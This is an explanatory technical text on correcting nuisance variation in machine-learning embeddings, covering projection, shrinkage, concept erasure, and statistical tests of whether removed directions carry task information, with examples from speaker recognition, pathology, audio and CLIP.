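Suppose a scanner shifts every embedding 3 units along an axis on which tumours and healthy tissue lie 5 units apart. Subtracting 3 units corrects for the scanner and keeps the difference between tissues, whereas projecting out the axis removes both. Subtracting the mean shift therefore preserves more information than projection when the shift is constant and each image's scanner is known. It does not correct random colour shifts that are as often warm as cool, because their mean is zero.

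Shrinkage needs a rule for how far to shrink. Suppose that along some direction the inputs' own means have variance $\sigma_b^2$, and that each view adds an independent movement with variance $\sigma_a^2$. If one multiplies a view's position by $c$, its average squared distance from the input's mean is $c^2\sigma_a^2 + (1-c)^2\sigma_b^2$, which is smallest at

$$c = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

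In the bird network under strong crops, colour has a variance of 2 within inputs and 1 between them, so the rule shrinks it to a third of its length. Shape has a variance of 3 within inputs and 9 between them, so it keeps three quarters of its length, although PCA ranked it as the leading nuisance. Shrinkage matters most for a frozen classifier or a search engine that compares distances, because a classifier trained afterwards can scale the direction up again.

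Projection, shrinkage and the mean shift all assume that one correction suits every input. Suppose blur moves photographs of birds along one axis and photographs of cars along another. A projection that handles both must delete both axes, so each group also loses an axis that was never a nuisance for it. With a thousand kinds of photograph, little of the embedding might be left. A linear correction, such as the one Yang, Li and Chen trained on shifted images, can move different inputs by different amounts, but the same matrix determines every move. Retraining the encoder avoids this limit because an encoder can respond to each input differently.

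To check the assumption, one can find the directions on some inputs, then compute the share of squared displacement that lies along them for each remaining input. An average share of 60% might mean 60% for every input, or nearly 100% for birds and very little for cars.

### Nuisance attribute projection

Speaker recognition has used projection for about twenty years under the name nuisance attribute projection, which grew out of the work by Solomonoff and colleagues on telephone channels. The method starts from pairs of recordings in which the speaker is the same and the channel differs. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. Projecting out the $k$ directions in $V$ leaves a total squared distance of

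$$\sum \lVert P\delta\rVert^2 = \sum \lVert\delta\rVert^2 - \sum \lVert V^\top\delta\rVert^2$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on $V$, so the best $V$ captures the most squared movement. Its columns are the leading $k$ eigenvectors of $\sum\delta\delta^\top$, which are the principal components of the uncentred differences. The formula does not include differences between speakers, so removing these directions may also remove information that identifies them.

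The attribute removed can be something other than the channel. In *Analyzing speaker verification embedding extractors and back-ends under language and channel mismatch*, Silnova, Stafylakis and colleagues (2022) removed directions for gender, language or source dataset. They compared this with removing the two leading principal components of all the embeddings, which they expected to reflect gender. Their test data, mostly in English, Cantonese and Mandarin, came from a 2021 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST. The figures are equal error rates, the rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right speaker.

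| Removed before scoring | Original network | Network fine-tuned on longer recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.16% | 10.02% |
| Two leading principal components | 10.07% | 9.94% |
| Gender | 9.71% | 8.51% |
| Language | 9.90% | 9.48% |
| Source dataset | 10.12% | 9.58% |

Removing the leading components hardly helped. Removing gender helped most with both networks, followed by language, while removing the source dataset helped noticeably only after fine-tuning. But the evaluation never paired a man's voice with a woman's, so gender could not help to reject an impostor. In a system where the impostor and the target speaker can differ in gender, the same direction would carry useful information. Silnova and colleagues could not clearly explain why the gain was so much larger after fine-tuning. In their full system, which scores each language with its own model, removing gender lowered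 the error only from 8.76% to 8.38%.

Removing dimensions from the other end of the ranking produced a larger gain. About half of the 256 dimensions varied very little, and linear discriminant analysis amplified the noise in them. Keeping 100 dimensions after that step instead of 200 lowered the error from 11.37% to 10.16%.

### Removing language from voices

In the 2026 TidyVoice challenge, entrants had to recognise speakers who might switch languages between recordings. The organisers supplied 3,666 training speakers and 808 development speakers in 40 languages. The final evaluation used 2,200 speakers in 38 other languages, without language labels. For Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, the answer was to keep the organisers' network, which represents a recording by 256 numbers, and project out language:

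1. Average the embeddings of each speaker's recordings in each language.
2. For every speaker with at least two languages, subtract one language's average from another's.
3. Scale each difference to length one.
4. Take the leading $k$ eigenvectors of the covariance of these differences as $V$.
5. Apply $I - VV^\top$ to every embedding, rescale it to length one, and compare embeddings by angle.

Averaging in the first step cancels much of the variation between recordings in the same language. Scaling in the third step gives every difference equal weight, so a few speakers whose embeddings shift a lot cannot determine the leading directions by themselves. Once $V$ is known, the correction needs no language labels and takes one matrix multiplication per recording.

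The system also used score normalisation, which adjusts each similarity score according to how similar the two recordings are to a set of other speakers.

| Scoring | Development error | Development cost | Evaluation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle only | 2.97% | 0.82 | |
| Angle and score normalisation | 2.70% | 0.64 | 8.92% |
| Projection ($k = 30$), angle and score normalisation | 2.18% | 0.73 | 8.40% |

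The cost column is calculated assuming that only one comparison in a hundred involves the same speaker, so it heavily penalises accepting impostors. The projection lowered the equal error rate but raised this cost from 0.64 to 0.73. By that measure, a bank or anyone else who needs a strict threshold would have done better without the projection. The two systems also used slightly different score normalisation settings, which may explain part of either change.

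More elaborate methods did worse. Hosseini-Kivanani trained a version of the network to identify speakers while preventing a second classifier from identifying their language. This version narrowed the gap between the easiest and hardest language conditions, but its overall development error was 4.39%. Adding linear discriminant analysis after the projection raised the evaluation error from 8.40% to 9.73%.

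The projection also left some language information in the embeddings. In the evaluation, the error was 6.77% when matching pairs shared a language and impostor pairs did not, and 8.93% when impostor pairs shared a language and matching pairs did not. One set of directions may suit some languages better than others. English makes up about 23% of the development recordings, while several languages, including Hausa and Yoruba, have fewer than 100 recordings each. Hosseini-Kivanani warns that the projection may under-correct for rare languages that behave differently from common ones, and suggests separate subspaces for language families.

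### Choosing the number of directions

$k$ has to be chosen by performance on the task. The distance between matching pairs can't determine it, because that distance falls with every direction removed and reaches zero when nothing is left of the embeddings. Hosseini-Kivanani tried eleven values of $k$ from 1 to 50. The error fell steadily up to 30 directions and was slightly higher at 50, which suggests that the later components overlap with information that identifies speakers.

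The development error of 2.18% makes the method look better than it is, however, because it was measured on the same speakers used to find the directions and choose $k$. The evaluation speakers were used for neither. Both errors fell by 0.52 points, which is a 19% reduction in the development error but only a 6% reduction in the evaluation error.

A cleaner procedure divides the data into three parts:

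1. Split the inputs into three groups, keeping everything from one speaker, patient or slide together.
2. Compute the directions from the first group.
3. For each $k$ in a list such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, project the embeddings and measure the task on the second group, with and without the alteration. If the final system will have a new classifier, train one for each $k$ on the first group.
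4. Choose the smallest $k$ that does about as well as the best.
5. Measure the result for that $k$ once, on the third group.

The values of $k$ tested have to include zero, so that the procedure can select leaving the embeddings unchanged, as it would have for the ordinary blood-cell network. Small differences in accuracy between values of $k$ may be noise. With 1,000 inputs and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about one percentage point, though it is somewhat smaller for the difference in accuracy between two values of $k$ tested on the same inputs. Choosing the smallest adequate $k$ also limits the damage if some of the directions carry content that was not needed for the test.

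If labels are scarce, one can set $k$ by the share of movement covered. In pathology work, Hou and Huang kept enough directions to cover 90% of the scanner movement, up to 16 directions. This rule is easy to apply but doesn't account for other information in the chosen directions, so it is safer for a method that corrects positions along them than for one that deletes them.

### When every recording moves its own way

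The clearest negative result comes from a study of music recordings, *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 6,705 three-second excerpts featuring 11 instruments and applied four effects at a range of strengths: changing the volume, filtering out high frequencies, adding reverberation, and lowering the resolution of the audio data ("bitcrushing"). They embedded the results with OpenL3, PANNs and CLAP, whose embeddings have 512, 2,048 and 1,024 dimensions respectively.

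For each instrument and effect, they looked for the direction along which position correlates most strongly with the strength of the effect, using a method called canonical correlation analysis. They then computed the squared rank correlation, which is 1 if the embeddings always move the same way along the direction as the effect gets stronger. These are the averages over instruments:

| Effect | OpenL3 | PANNs | CLAP |
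|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Reverberation | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Bitcrushing | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Volume | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With correlations this high, one might expect a projection to remove the effect. Deng and colleagues estimated the directions in five ways:

- the direction most correlated with strength over all recordings of an instrument;
- the main directions among those found for each recording separately;
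- a principal component of the displacements, either the one with the largest variance or the one whose variance is largest relative to that of the original embeddings;
- the average displacement;
- the direction that best separates altered from unaltered recordings, found by linear discriminant analysis.

They projected each estimated nuisance direction out of the embeddings and trained a classifier to recognise the instrument. They trained it on clean recordings and tested it on altered ones, then did the reverse. In most cases, accuracy still fell as the effect got stronger. Removing the most correlated direction or the discriminant direction changed almost nothing. Removing the average displacement often raised the AUC by 0.003 to 0.01, but sometimes lowered it by as much and in many cases left it unchanged. Removing the largest principal component or the directions pooled from single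 recordings gave similar results, but lowered the AUC more often.

Correlation measures how regularly the embeddings move along a direction, not how much of their movement lies there, so the strong correlation is compatible with the failed removal. Suppose each extra unit of reverberation moves every recording's embedding 1 unit along a shared direction and 10 units along its own direction, with all these directions perpendicular to one another. If the clean recordings all start at the same point on the shared direction, position along it gives the reverberation strength exactly, so the correlation is 1. But the squared movement is $1^2 + 10^2 = 101$, so deleting the shared direction removes only about 1% of it.

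PCA would select the same direction. The shared direction has a mean squared movement of 1, while each private direction has only 100/600, or about 0.17, because only one of the 600 recordings moves along it. One could also delete the private directions, but a new recording would have its own, which the data did not contain. In this case, the problem is visible in the leading direction's low share of the movement, 1%, but not in the correlation.

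The correlated direction can be good for detecting an effect but nearly useless for removing it, because the method favors axes where little else varies. If the other variation is independent along each axis, the method weights an axis by the effect's movement there divided by the variance from everything else. Suppose the effect moves embeddings 5 units along an axis where recordings already differ with a variance of 400, and 1 unit along an axis where that variance is 0.01. The weights are 5/400 = 0.0125 and 1/0.01 = 100, so the direction lies almost entirely along the second axis, and deleting it removes about 1 of the 26 units of squared movement. Linear discriminant analysis uses the same kind of division, which probably explains why these two projections changed so little.

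Plots of the movements support this explanation. When a recording traced a continuous path as the effect grew stronger, the path was roughly straight, but its direction differed between recordings. Deng and colleagues also found that the directions computed for single recordings spread over many dimensions, but this is weaker evidence. Each direction matched strength perfectly, for every recording, model and effect, and a perfect match is nearly guaranteed when there are far more dimensions than strengths. For example, there are only 12 whole bit depths from 4 to 15, and in 512 dimensions some direction will almost always put 12 points in any given order. The spread may therefore partly reflect the many directions that would fit each recording. The failed removals are better evidence because they measured performance on the task.

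### Scanner and stain corrections in pathology

In embeddings of stained tissue slides, the hospital that prepared the slide is a strong nuisance variable. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on tissue from five centres. A linear classifier using embeddings from one encoder, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83%. When a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the wrong cancer type, over 95% of the neighbours that caused the error came from the same centre as the test image, compared with 20% expected by chance.

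Correcting finished embeddings takes less compute than the other remedy. Hou and Huang compared several such corrections on the SCORPION images, again using the average distance between an image's embedding and that of the same tissue on the reference scanner. A "new" scanner is one they left out when fitting the correction.

| Correction | Prost40M, known scanner | Prost40M, new scanner | DistillPath, known scanner | DistillPath, new scanner |
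|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.65 | 18.65 | 17.55 | 17.55 |
| Mean shift | 11.33 | 15.94 | 13.81 | 15.84 |
| Shrinkage of scanner directions | 13.18 | 14.80 | 13.81 | 14.69 |
| Linear correction | 9.64 | 13.29 | 14.45 | 15.42 |
| Prediction from the same slide | 11.47 | 13.87 | 13.84 | 14.68 |

The last row is the paper's own method. To correct one region of a slide, it matches each of the nine other available regions to similar tissue from the reference scanner and finds the median difference along the scanner directions. A map learned from rescanned slides turns that difference into a predicted shift, which the method subtracts from the region's embedding, changing it only along the scanner directions.

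No correction was best in every case. The linear correction gave the smallest distances for Prost40M, but on a new scanner it moved 19.6% of the images appreciably further from their partners, which an average distance can hide. The prediction from the same slide did this to 3.1% of the images.

When Hou and Huang replaced the nine regions with tissue from another slide on the same scanner, most of the improvement remained. The slide's own regions accounted for only 6% to 9% of it. Unlike the movements in the music recordings, a large part of the scanner's effect therefore carries over from slide to slide, which a shared correction requires.

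They did not test whether the corrected embeddings improve a diagnosis. A smaller distance between embeddings is not enough to show an improvement, since a correction that sent every image to the same point would reduce the distance to zero but also remove the information needed for a diagnosis.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that trains on small image tiles of matching tissue under ten staining protocols and five scanners. Each training step uses two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations in the tissue. Given a tile from one combination, the encoder must pick the matching tile from 900 in the other. All the candidates share a stain and a scanner, so the encoder can't use either to find the match. The method trains small added matrices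 that amount to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters. All seven encoders reached their best versions within the first 200 steps.

Its main measure is a robustness index, the fraction of an image's nearest neighbours that match it in tissue class, counting only neighbours that match it in either class or hospital but not both. The index rose for all seven encoders, including from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2, which started highest. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers also used the index to choose when to stop training.

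Other tests did not have this problem. On combinations absent from training, the encoders' accuracy at finding the matching tile among 256 candidates rose from 75.2–97.8% to 99.1–99.7% across scanners, and from 56.0–83.0% to 88.3–93.1% across stains. The average AUC over 38 whole-slide classification tasks rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

On one tissue classification dataset, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The encoders may have stopped using hospital signatures as a shortcut, or they may have lost biological information, and the experiments do not show which. Lost biological information is a concern because tiles with different stains come from neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells. Training may therefore teach an encoder to ignore small biological differences.

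Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report similar gains for ten encoders, with the average robustness index rising from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the leading principal component of Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph nodes from five hospitals separated hospitals and scanners. When they clustered the images by their full embeddings, agreement with the hospital was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement with the presence of cancer was 0.00. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.01 and 0.67, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. The leading component had changed from holding nuisance to holding content, so it would be dangerous to apply a projection estimated on the old encoder to the new one. Others can't yet repeat the procedure, because as of September 2026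 the preprint did not describe the training data or the objective, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*.

These results can't show whether fine-tuning works better than correcting finished embeddings, because Hou and Huang measured distances, while the fine-tuning papers report results for neighbours and predictions. Fine-tuning has stronger evidence of better predictions, but it requires matched images and access to the encoder's weights, and anyone who has stored embeddings from the old encoder must recompute them.

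### A projection for images and captions

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, embeds images and texts in the same space. To classify an image, one compares its embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a heron" and picks the most similar. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, first showed that adapting CLIP to new data can make it fragile. They used wildlife photographs from four locations. A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings averaged 83.0% accuracy when trained on the test location and 60.2% when trained only on the other three. Fine-tuning the image encoder raised accuracy from 33.9% to 63.6% on animals in the training data, but lowered it from 34.5% to 24.6% on other animals.

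Their remedy has three stages and leaves CLIP's own weights alone:

1. Collect interventional data, in which someone has deliberately changed some factors, from either images or text.
2. Use these data to estimate a linear projection onto the factors that stay the same across environments.
3. Project both the image embeddings and the text embeddings, and compare them in the smaller space.

Projecting the text embeddings as well matters because cosine similarity divides by their length. It doesn't change the dot products, since for a perpendicular projection $P$, $Pz$ has the same dot product with a text embedding $t$ as with $Pt$. But if much of $t$ lies along the deleted directions, dividing by its full length would shrink the cosine similarity even though that part no longer contributes to the dot product.

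Song and colleagues argue that CLIP's embedding is a linear mixture of invariant factors $c$ and variable factors $s$, which one can write as

$$z = Bc + Gs$$

A change in $s$ then moves the embedding by $G\,\Delta s$, which lies in the column space of $G$ for every image. If the mixture is linear, the same set of directions works for every input, and a linear map can recover the invariant factors. The audio study is a reason for caution about extending this to other models. CLAP learns from paired sound and text much as CLIP learns from paired images and text, yet the changes in its embeddings did not lie in one small shared subspace.

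They tested the method on DomainBed, a collection of datasets with changing environments, and on altered versions of ImageNet, and report that it significantly improved CLIP's performance. Their theory gives a condition under which the invariant predictor has the lower risk in new environments. It does not guarantee a gain in every case, because removing the variable factors also removes any useful information they carried. Their example treats the shapes of a bird's wings and beak as invariant and its feather colour as variable, which would not suit identifying species by plumage.

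### Removing a feature with the help of labels

Augmentations that don't change the pond behind a duck can't reveal the embedding direction that encodes water. If each picture's background is labeled, we can use the labels to look for that direction directly. But someone must first think to label the background, whereas the displacements that augmentations cause in the embedding can reveal directions nobody had named.

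Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted label, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats until the label is no longer predictable. When the unwanted feature correlates with the task, INLP can also delete features the task needs. Suppose $w$ measures water and $m$ measures the shape of the bird. The first round might correctly delete $w$, but $m$ still predicts water because waterbirds are usually photographed there, so the next round deletes $m$ as well.

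Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the unwanted label, and makes the smallest change to the embeddings that achieves this. If the background label depends only on $w$, it turns the two coordinates into

$$(w,\ m) \;\longrightarrow\; (0,\ m - 0.8w)$$

The result is uncorrelated with water in the training data, as required, but it still contains $w$ with the opposite sign. If positive $w$ means water and positive $m$ means a waterbird, a duck on a pond ($w = m = 1$) scores 0.2, while a duck on a lawn ($w = -1$, $m = 1$) scores 1.8. The duck on the pond is the ordinary case, yet it now lies closer to the dividing line.

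*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) reports this reversal in real embeddings. After INLP or LEACE, classifiers did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. The paper also reports that, on synthetic data, LEACE blocked prediction of the unwanted label but left information about the unwanted feature, as expected from the formula.

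Their alternative, joint subspace estimation, uses labels for both the task and the unwanted feature. It trains two linear classifiers together, one for the bird and one for the background, with their directions constrained to be perpendicular. It then sets aside the bird's direction and retrains the pair on what remains, repeating this until it finds no more directions for the bird. It removes the background direction found at that point, then starts again to look for a second.

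Two statistical tests determine when to stop, which sets $k$. A direction counts as background only if it predicts the background better than always guessing the more common kind, and better than it predicts the bird. INLP already uses the first condition. The second prevents the mistake in the example, because the shape of the bird predicts the bird better than it predicts water.

Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a spurious correlation and tested them on data without it. Their method beat the other removal methods on synthetic data, Waterbirds and photographs of faces, especially when the correlation was strong. It did about as well as the best of the others on pairs of sentences, where the task was to detect a contradiction and the unwanted feature was a pair of exclamation marks. They suspect that the two features overlap in the embeddings for this task, which would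 conflict with the requirement that the directions be perpendicular.

They also trained a language model only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so that training would not make it rely on them. Removing the exclamation-mark directions from this model should not reduce its accuracy, but every method except joint subspace estimation did reduce it. The drop was larger when the correlation was stronger in the data used to find the directions.

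## Testing whether a direction carries only nuisance

A direction that looks like nuisance in the displacements may still carry something the task needs, so one has to test it before relying on the projection. As before, the columns of $V$ are the chosen directions and $P = I - VV^\top$ deletes them. An embedding $z$ then has a removed part, $VV^\top z$, and a kept part, $Pz$. Six tests are useful, roughly in this order:

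| Test | Expected result if the directions carry only nuisance |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the directions that separate the classes | No more than for comparable random directions |
| A classifier trained on the removed part alone | No better than guessing |
| Accuracy after removal | Higher on altered inputs, and no lower for any class on unaltered inputs |
| Removal of random directions with the same variance | Less gain on altered inputs, or more harm to unaltered ones |
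| New inputs and new alterations | The gain persists |
| Swapping the removed part between inputs | The output stays the same |

### The blood-cell networks

Kirti and Zylberberg ran several of these tests on networks that classify blood cells. Their dataset, BloodMNIST, has 11,959 images for training, 1,712 for validation and 3,421 for testing. They used a ResNet-18, a fairly small network that turns each image into 512 numbers and passes them to a linear classifier. They distorted the images in 11 ways, including defocus blur, at five severities, which gave 55 corrupted versions of each image. They centred the displacements before finding the 50 leading directions by singular value decomposition, so those directions would not include a shift common to all the corruptions.

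They trained some of the networks with a penalty for noise along the directions that carry the class. Suppose that class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the images and has the average embedding $\mu_c$, and let $W$ be the covariance of embeddings around their class averages. In these terms, the penalty is

$$\sum_c p_c^2\, \mu_c^\top W \mu_c$$

Each term measures how much embeddings vary within classes in the direction of one class's average embedding. For example, take two equally common classes with averages (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and let the variance within classes be $a$ along the first axis and $b$ along the second. The penalty is 0.25 × 16$a$ + 0.25 × 16$a$ = 8$a$, which doesn't depend on $b$. The network can therefore lower the penalty by moving variation from the first axis to the second, without reducing the total.

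Another group of networks had a different penalty, which pushed the class averages to be perpendicular and equally long. Kirti and Zylberberg trained three networks of each kind, all with weight decay:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Movement within the class directions | Effect of removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 57.9% | 61.0% | Accuracy falls |
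| Perpendicular class averages | 97.8% | 57.3% | 57.9% | Accuracy falls |
| Noise penalty | 97.4% | 61.0% | 16.3% | Accuracy rises |

With no directions removed, the noise penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.1 points. Training included flips, rotations and mild crops but none of the 11 corruptions, so the separation learned in training carried over to new kinds of noise. The noise also spread over more directions. In the ordinary networks, 11 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in the 50 leading directions, compared with 33 in the penalised networks. This fits the two-class example, since the penalty does not restrict noise outside the class directions.

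### Overlap with the class directions

To measure the overlap, Kirti and Zylberberg took the space that the eight class averages span and computed the share of squared displacement inside it. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span this space, the share is

$$\frac{\sum \lVert Q^\top \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

If the corruptions moved embeddings equally in all 512 dimensions, the eight class directions would hold 8/512, or about 1.6%, of the movement. The penalty reduced their share from about 39 times this baseline in the ordinary networks to about ten times, or 16.3%, in the penalised networks.

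The average is the same when the movement is uneven, as long as we draw the eight directions at random with no preferred orientation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) proves this by symmetry. Because no direction is preferred, the average of all random projections onto $k$ of $d$ dimensions must be a multiple of the identity matrix. That multiple is $k/d$ because each projection keeps $k$ dimensions.

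Uneven movement does make single draws less predictable. Wang and colleagues measure the unevenness by the participation ratio, the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals $r$ when $r$ directions have equal variance and the others have none. For the strong crops of the bird photographs, with variances of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0, it is 5.5²/13.25, or about 2.3. When the ratio and $k$ are both much smaller than $d$, the share that $k$ random directions hold has a standard deviation of about

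$$\frac{k}{d}\sqrt{\frac{2}{k \cdot \mathrm{PR}}}$$

With $k = 8$ and a participation ratio (PR) of 11, this is about 0.24 percentage points, so nearly all random draws would contain between 1% and 2% of the movement, and chance in this sense cannot explain 16.3%. By a related measure, the movement in the ordinary networks had an effective dimension of about 11.

However, class directions are not drawn uniformly at random. A network's embeddings may vary mainly along 20 of the 512 dimensions, and both the classes and the corruptions then have to use those 20. Eight random directions within them would hold 40% of any movement spread evenly over the 20. Against that baseline, 61.0% is only moderately high and 16.3% is low. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a study of software that flags unusual images, gives some reason to expect such sharing. It proposes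 that colour changes move embeddings along directions where the embeddings already vary a lot.

A matched baseline takes this unevenness into account. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) used one to test whether neural activity varied along different directions while a monkey prepared to reach and while it moved. They recorded 127 and 98 neurons from two monkeys and compared the ten leading components of each phase. For the baseline, they drew random sets of ten directions according to the covariance of the recordings, so that directions with more activity were more likely to appear. The real components overlapped less than the random ones, which is evidence that the two phases were actively separated, since having many dimensions would not by itself explain such low overlap.

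The same method works for embeddings:

1. Compute the covariance of the embeddings, with altered and unaltered inputs together.
2. Draw $k$ random vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and make them perpendicular.
3. Compute the share of squared displacement along them.
4. Repeat this many times, and find how often the random share is lower than the share along the class directions.

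*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* used 1,000 such draws. Kirti and Zylberberg compared their networks only with one another, not with a matched baseline, so their figures show that the penalty separated noise from class, but not whether 16.3% is higher or lower than expected.

The space spanned by the eight class averages also includes the overall average embedding, which doesn't distinguish the classes. If a blur only shrinks every embedding towards zero, some of that movement therefore counts as overlap. Subtracting the overall average from each class average leaves seven directions that contain only differences between classes.

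### Predicting the answer from the removed part

A direction can carry information about the class even if it has low overlap with the class averages. For example, two types of cell could have the same average along a direction, but one type could vary much more than the other. A more sensitive test is to train a classifier on the $k$ numbers in $V^\top z$ and see whether it predicts the class of new inputs.

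The baseline for guessing depends on the class sizes. Neutrophils appear in 19.5% of the BloodMNIST training images, so always answering "neutrophil" would score about 19.5%, compared with 12.5% if the eight classes were equal. The classifier can also succeed by memorising. In text, for example, the same words appear in training and test sentences, so a classifier can learn an arbitrary label for each word. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second classifier on random labels attached to words, and subtract its score from the first classifier's.

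Even a score well above chance needs a baseline, because almost any small set of directions holds some information. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a language model's embeddings and tested whether the model could still judge if one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, accuracy sometimes matched that of the full embeddings and sometimes fell far below it. One should therefore compare the score for $V$ with the scores of the same classifier trained on many random sets of $k$ directions.

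A part of the embedding labelled "style" can still carry information about the class, as it did to a large degree in the image generator in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026), which has separate parts for meaning and style. Of the design changes tested, shrinking the style part had the largest effect on this leakage. The leakage was also worse in datasets with more variety within each class. It was worst for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and mildest for handwritten digits. These results are another reason to keep $k$ small and to repeat the test for each value of $k$.

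If the classifier succeeds, the removed part contains information about the answer, but deleting it may still do no harm. The kept part may hold the same information, as when both the bill and the legs identify a bird. The classifier may also have learned a spurious link, such as the one between ponds and ducks. If a linear classifier fails, the information may still be encoded nonlinearly, so a small neural network is worth trying too.

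### Accuracy after removal

The most direct test is to delete the directions and measure task performance separately on altered and unaltered inputs. Kirti and Zylberberg deleted directions from the embeddings of corrupted images only. In the penalised networks, deleting ten directions raised accuracy on these images from 60.9% to 69.3%. Accuracy on clean images was 97.4%, so the deletion recovered about 23% of the accuracy lost to corruption.

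An engineer who cannot tell which images are corrupted has to apply the projection to all of them. If removal gains $g$ points on altered inputs and costs $h$ points on unaltered ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of altered inputs exceeds

$$\frac{h}{g + h}$$

If the projection gains 8.4 points on corrupted inputs and loses an assumed 2 points on clean ones, at least 19% of the inputs would have to be corrupted for it to help overall. It would do more harm than good at a hospital that seldom has blurred images.

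An average can also hide damage to one class. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) deleted part-of-speech information from the embeddings of BERT, a language model, and tested how well it then predicted words. For each category, one of their methods, mean projection, deletes the direction from the average embedding of all the other categories to the average embedding of that one. With 12 broad categories, overall accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.9%. In a breakdown by category, accuracy on verbs did not change, but accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 88% to 21%.

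When accuracy falls after projection, the cause may be the classifier rather than the embeddings. Kirti and Zylberberg kept the original classifier frozen, so the drops in accuracy in their ordinary networks show that this classifier relied on the deleted directions. A new classifier trained on the remaining part of the embeddings might have recovered some of the accuracy, as a new threshold did for the bills of different lengths. If a retrained classifier does no better, the projection has probably removed information that the task needs.

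Putting some of the deleted information back can also show what was lost. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct grammatical labels after deleting them. Accuracy then reached about 97% after mean projection, but only 87% for grammatical relations after iterative nullspace projection, which had deleted many more directions. The second method must therefore have destroyed other information as well. The same check works for a colour direction. If removing it makes the task performance worse, one can measure the colour cast of each picture and give it to the classifier as an extra input. If accuracy recovers, the classifier had been using the colour, and if it doesn't, the projection has deleted something else.

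### Random directions of matched variance

Deleting any direction loses some information, so a drop in accuracy means little unless it is compared with the drop from deleting random directions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes a property from a language model's embeddings and observes how the model's behaviour changes. If this does more damage than deleting random directions, that suggests the model uses the property. Deleting nuisance directions should do less damage than deleting random ones when the inputs are unaltered.

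Comparing the result with the effect of deleting random directions can change the conclusion. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical relations, they deleted 779 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. Deleting 779 random directions lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that the model relied on grammar. Mean projection deleted only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0%.

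Deleting the same number of random directions can be too weak a control. A uniformly random direction holds about $1/d$ of the variance, and a selected direction usually holds much more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, depending on the representation, compared with averages of 0.049% to 0.259% for random directions. Deleting the learned direction is a far larger edit, so it could do more damage even if the information in it were not especially important. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own control, which matched the number of directions but not how strongly the model used them.

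One can match the size of the edit by subtracting a vector of the same length along a random direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that removing a chosen direction from a model that handles text and images had an effect of 15.2 percentage points. Edits of matched size along 20 random directions had an average effect of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none came close to 15.2.

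This kind of matching can push an embedding somewhere new instead of deleting part of it. If the embedding extends 4 units along the chosen direction but only 0.5 along the random one, subtracting 4 units along the random direction leaves −3.5. For a true deletion, one can draw random directions according to the covariance of the embeddings, as in the matched baseline for overlap, and use only those along which the variance between unaltered inputs is close to that along the chosen directions.

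The number of draws matters too, since a single random set may do unusually little or great harm. With 20 draws, the strongest possible result is that the chosen directions rank first out of 21, which would happen by chance 4.8% of the time. A thousand draws are practical when each requires only a projection and a linear classifier.

### New inputs and new alterations

Kirti and Zylberberg first found the directions on the same corrupted test images that they used to measure accuracy. Removing ten directions then raised accuracy in the penalised networks by 15.5 points, to 76.4%. This figure is optimistic because the directions fit chance variation in those images' displacements as well as the regular effects of blur or noise, and new images do not share that chance variation. When they found the directions on the validation images instead, test accuracy rose by only 8.4 points, to 69.3%.

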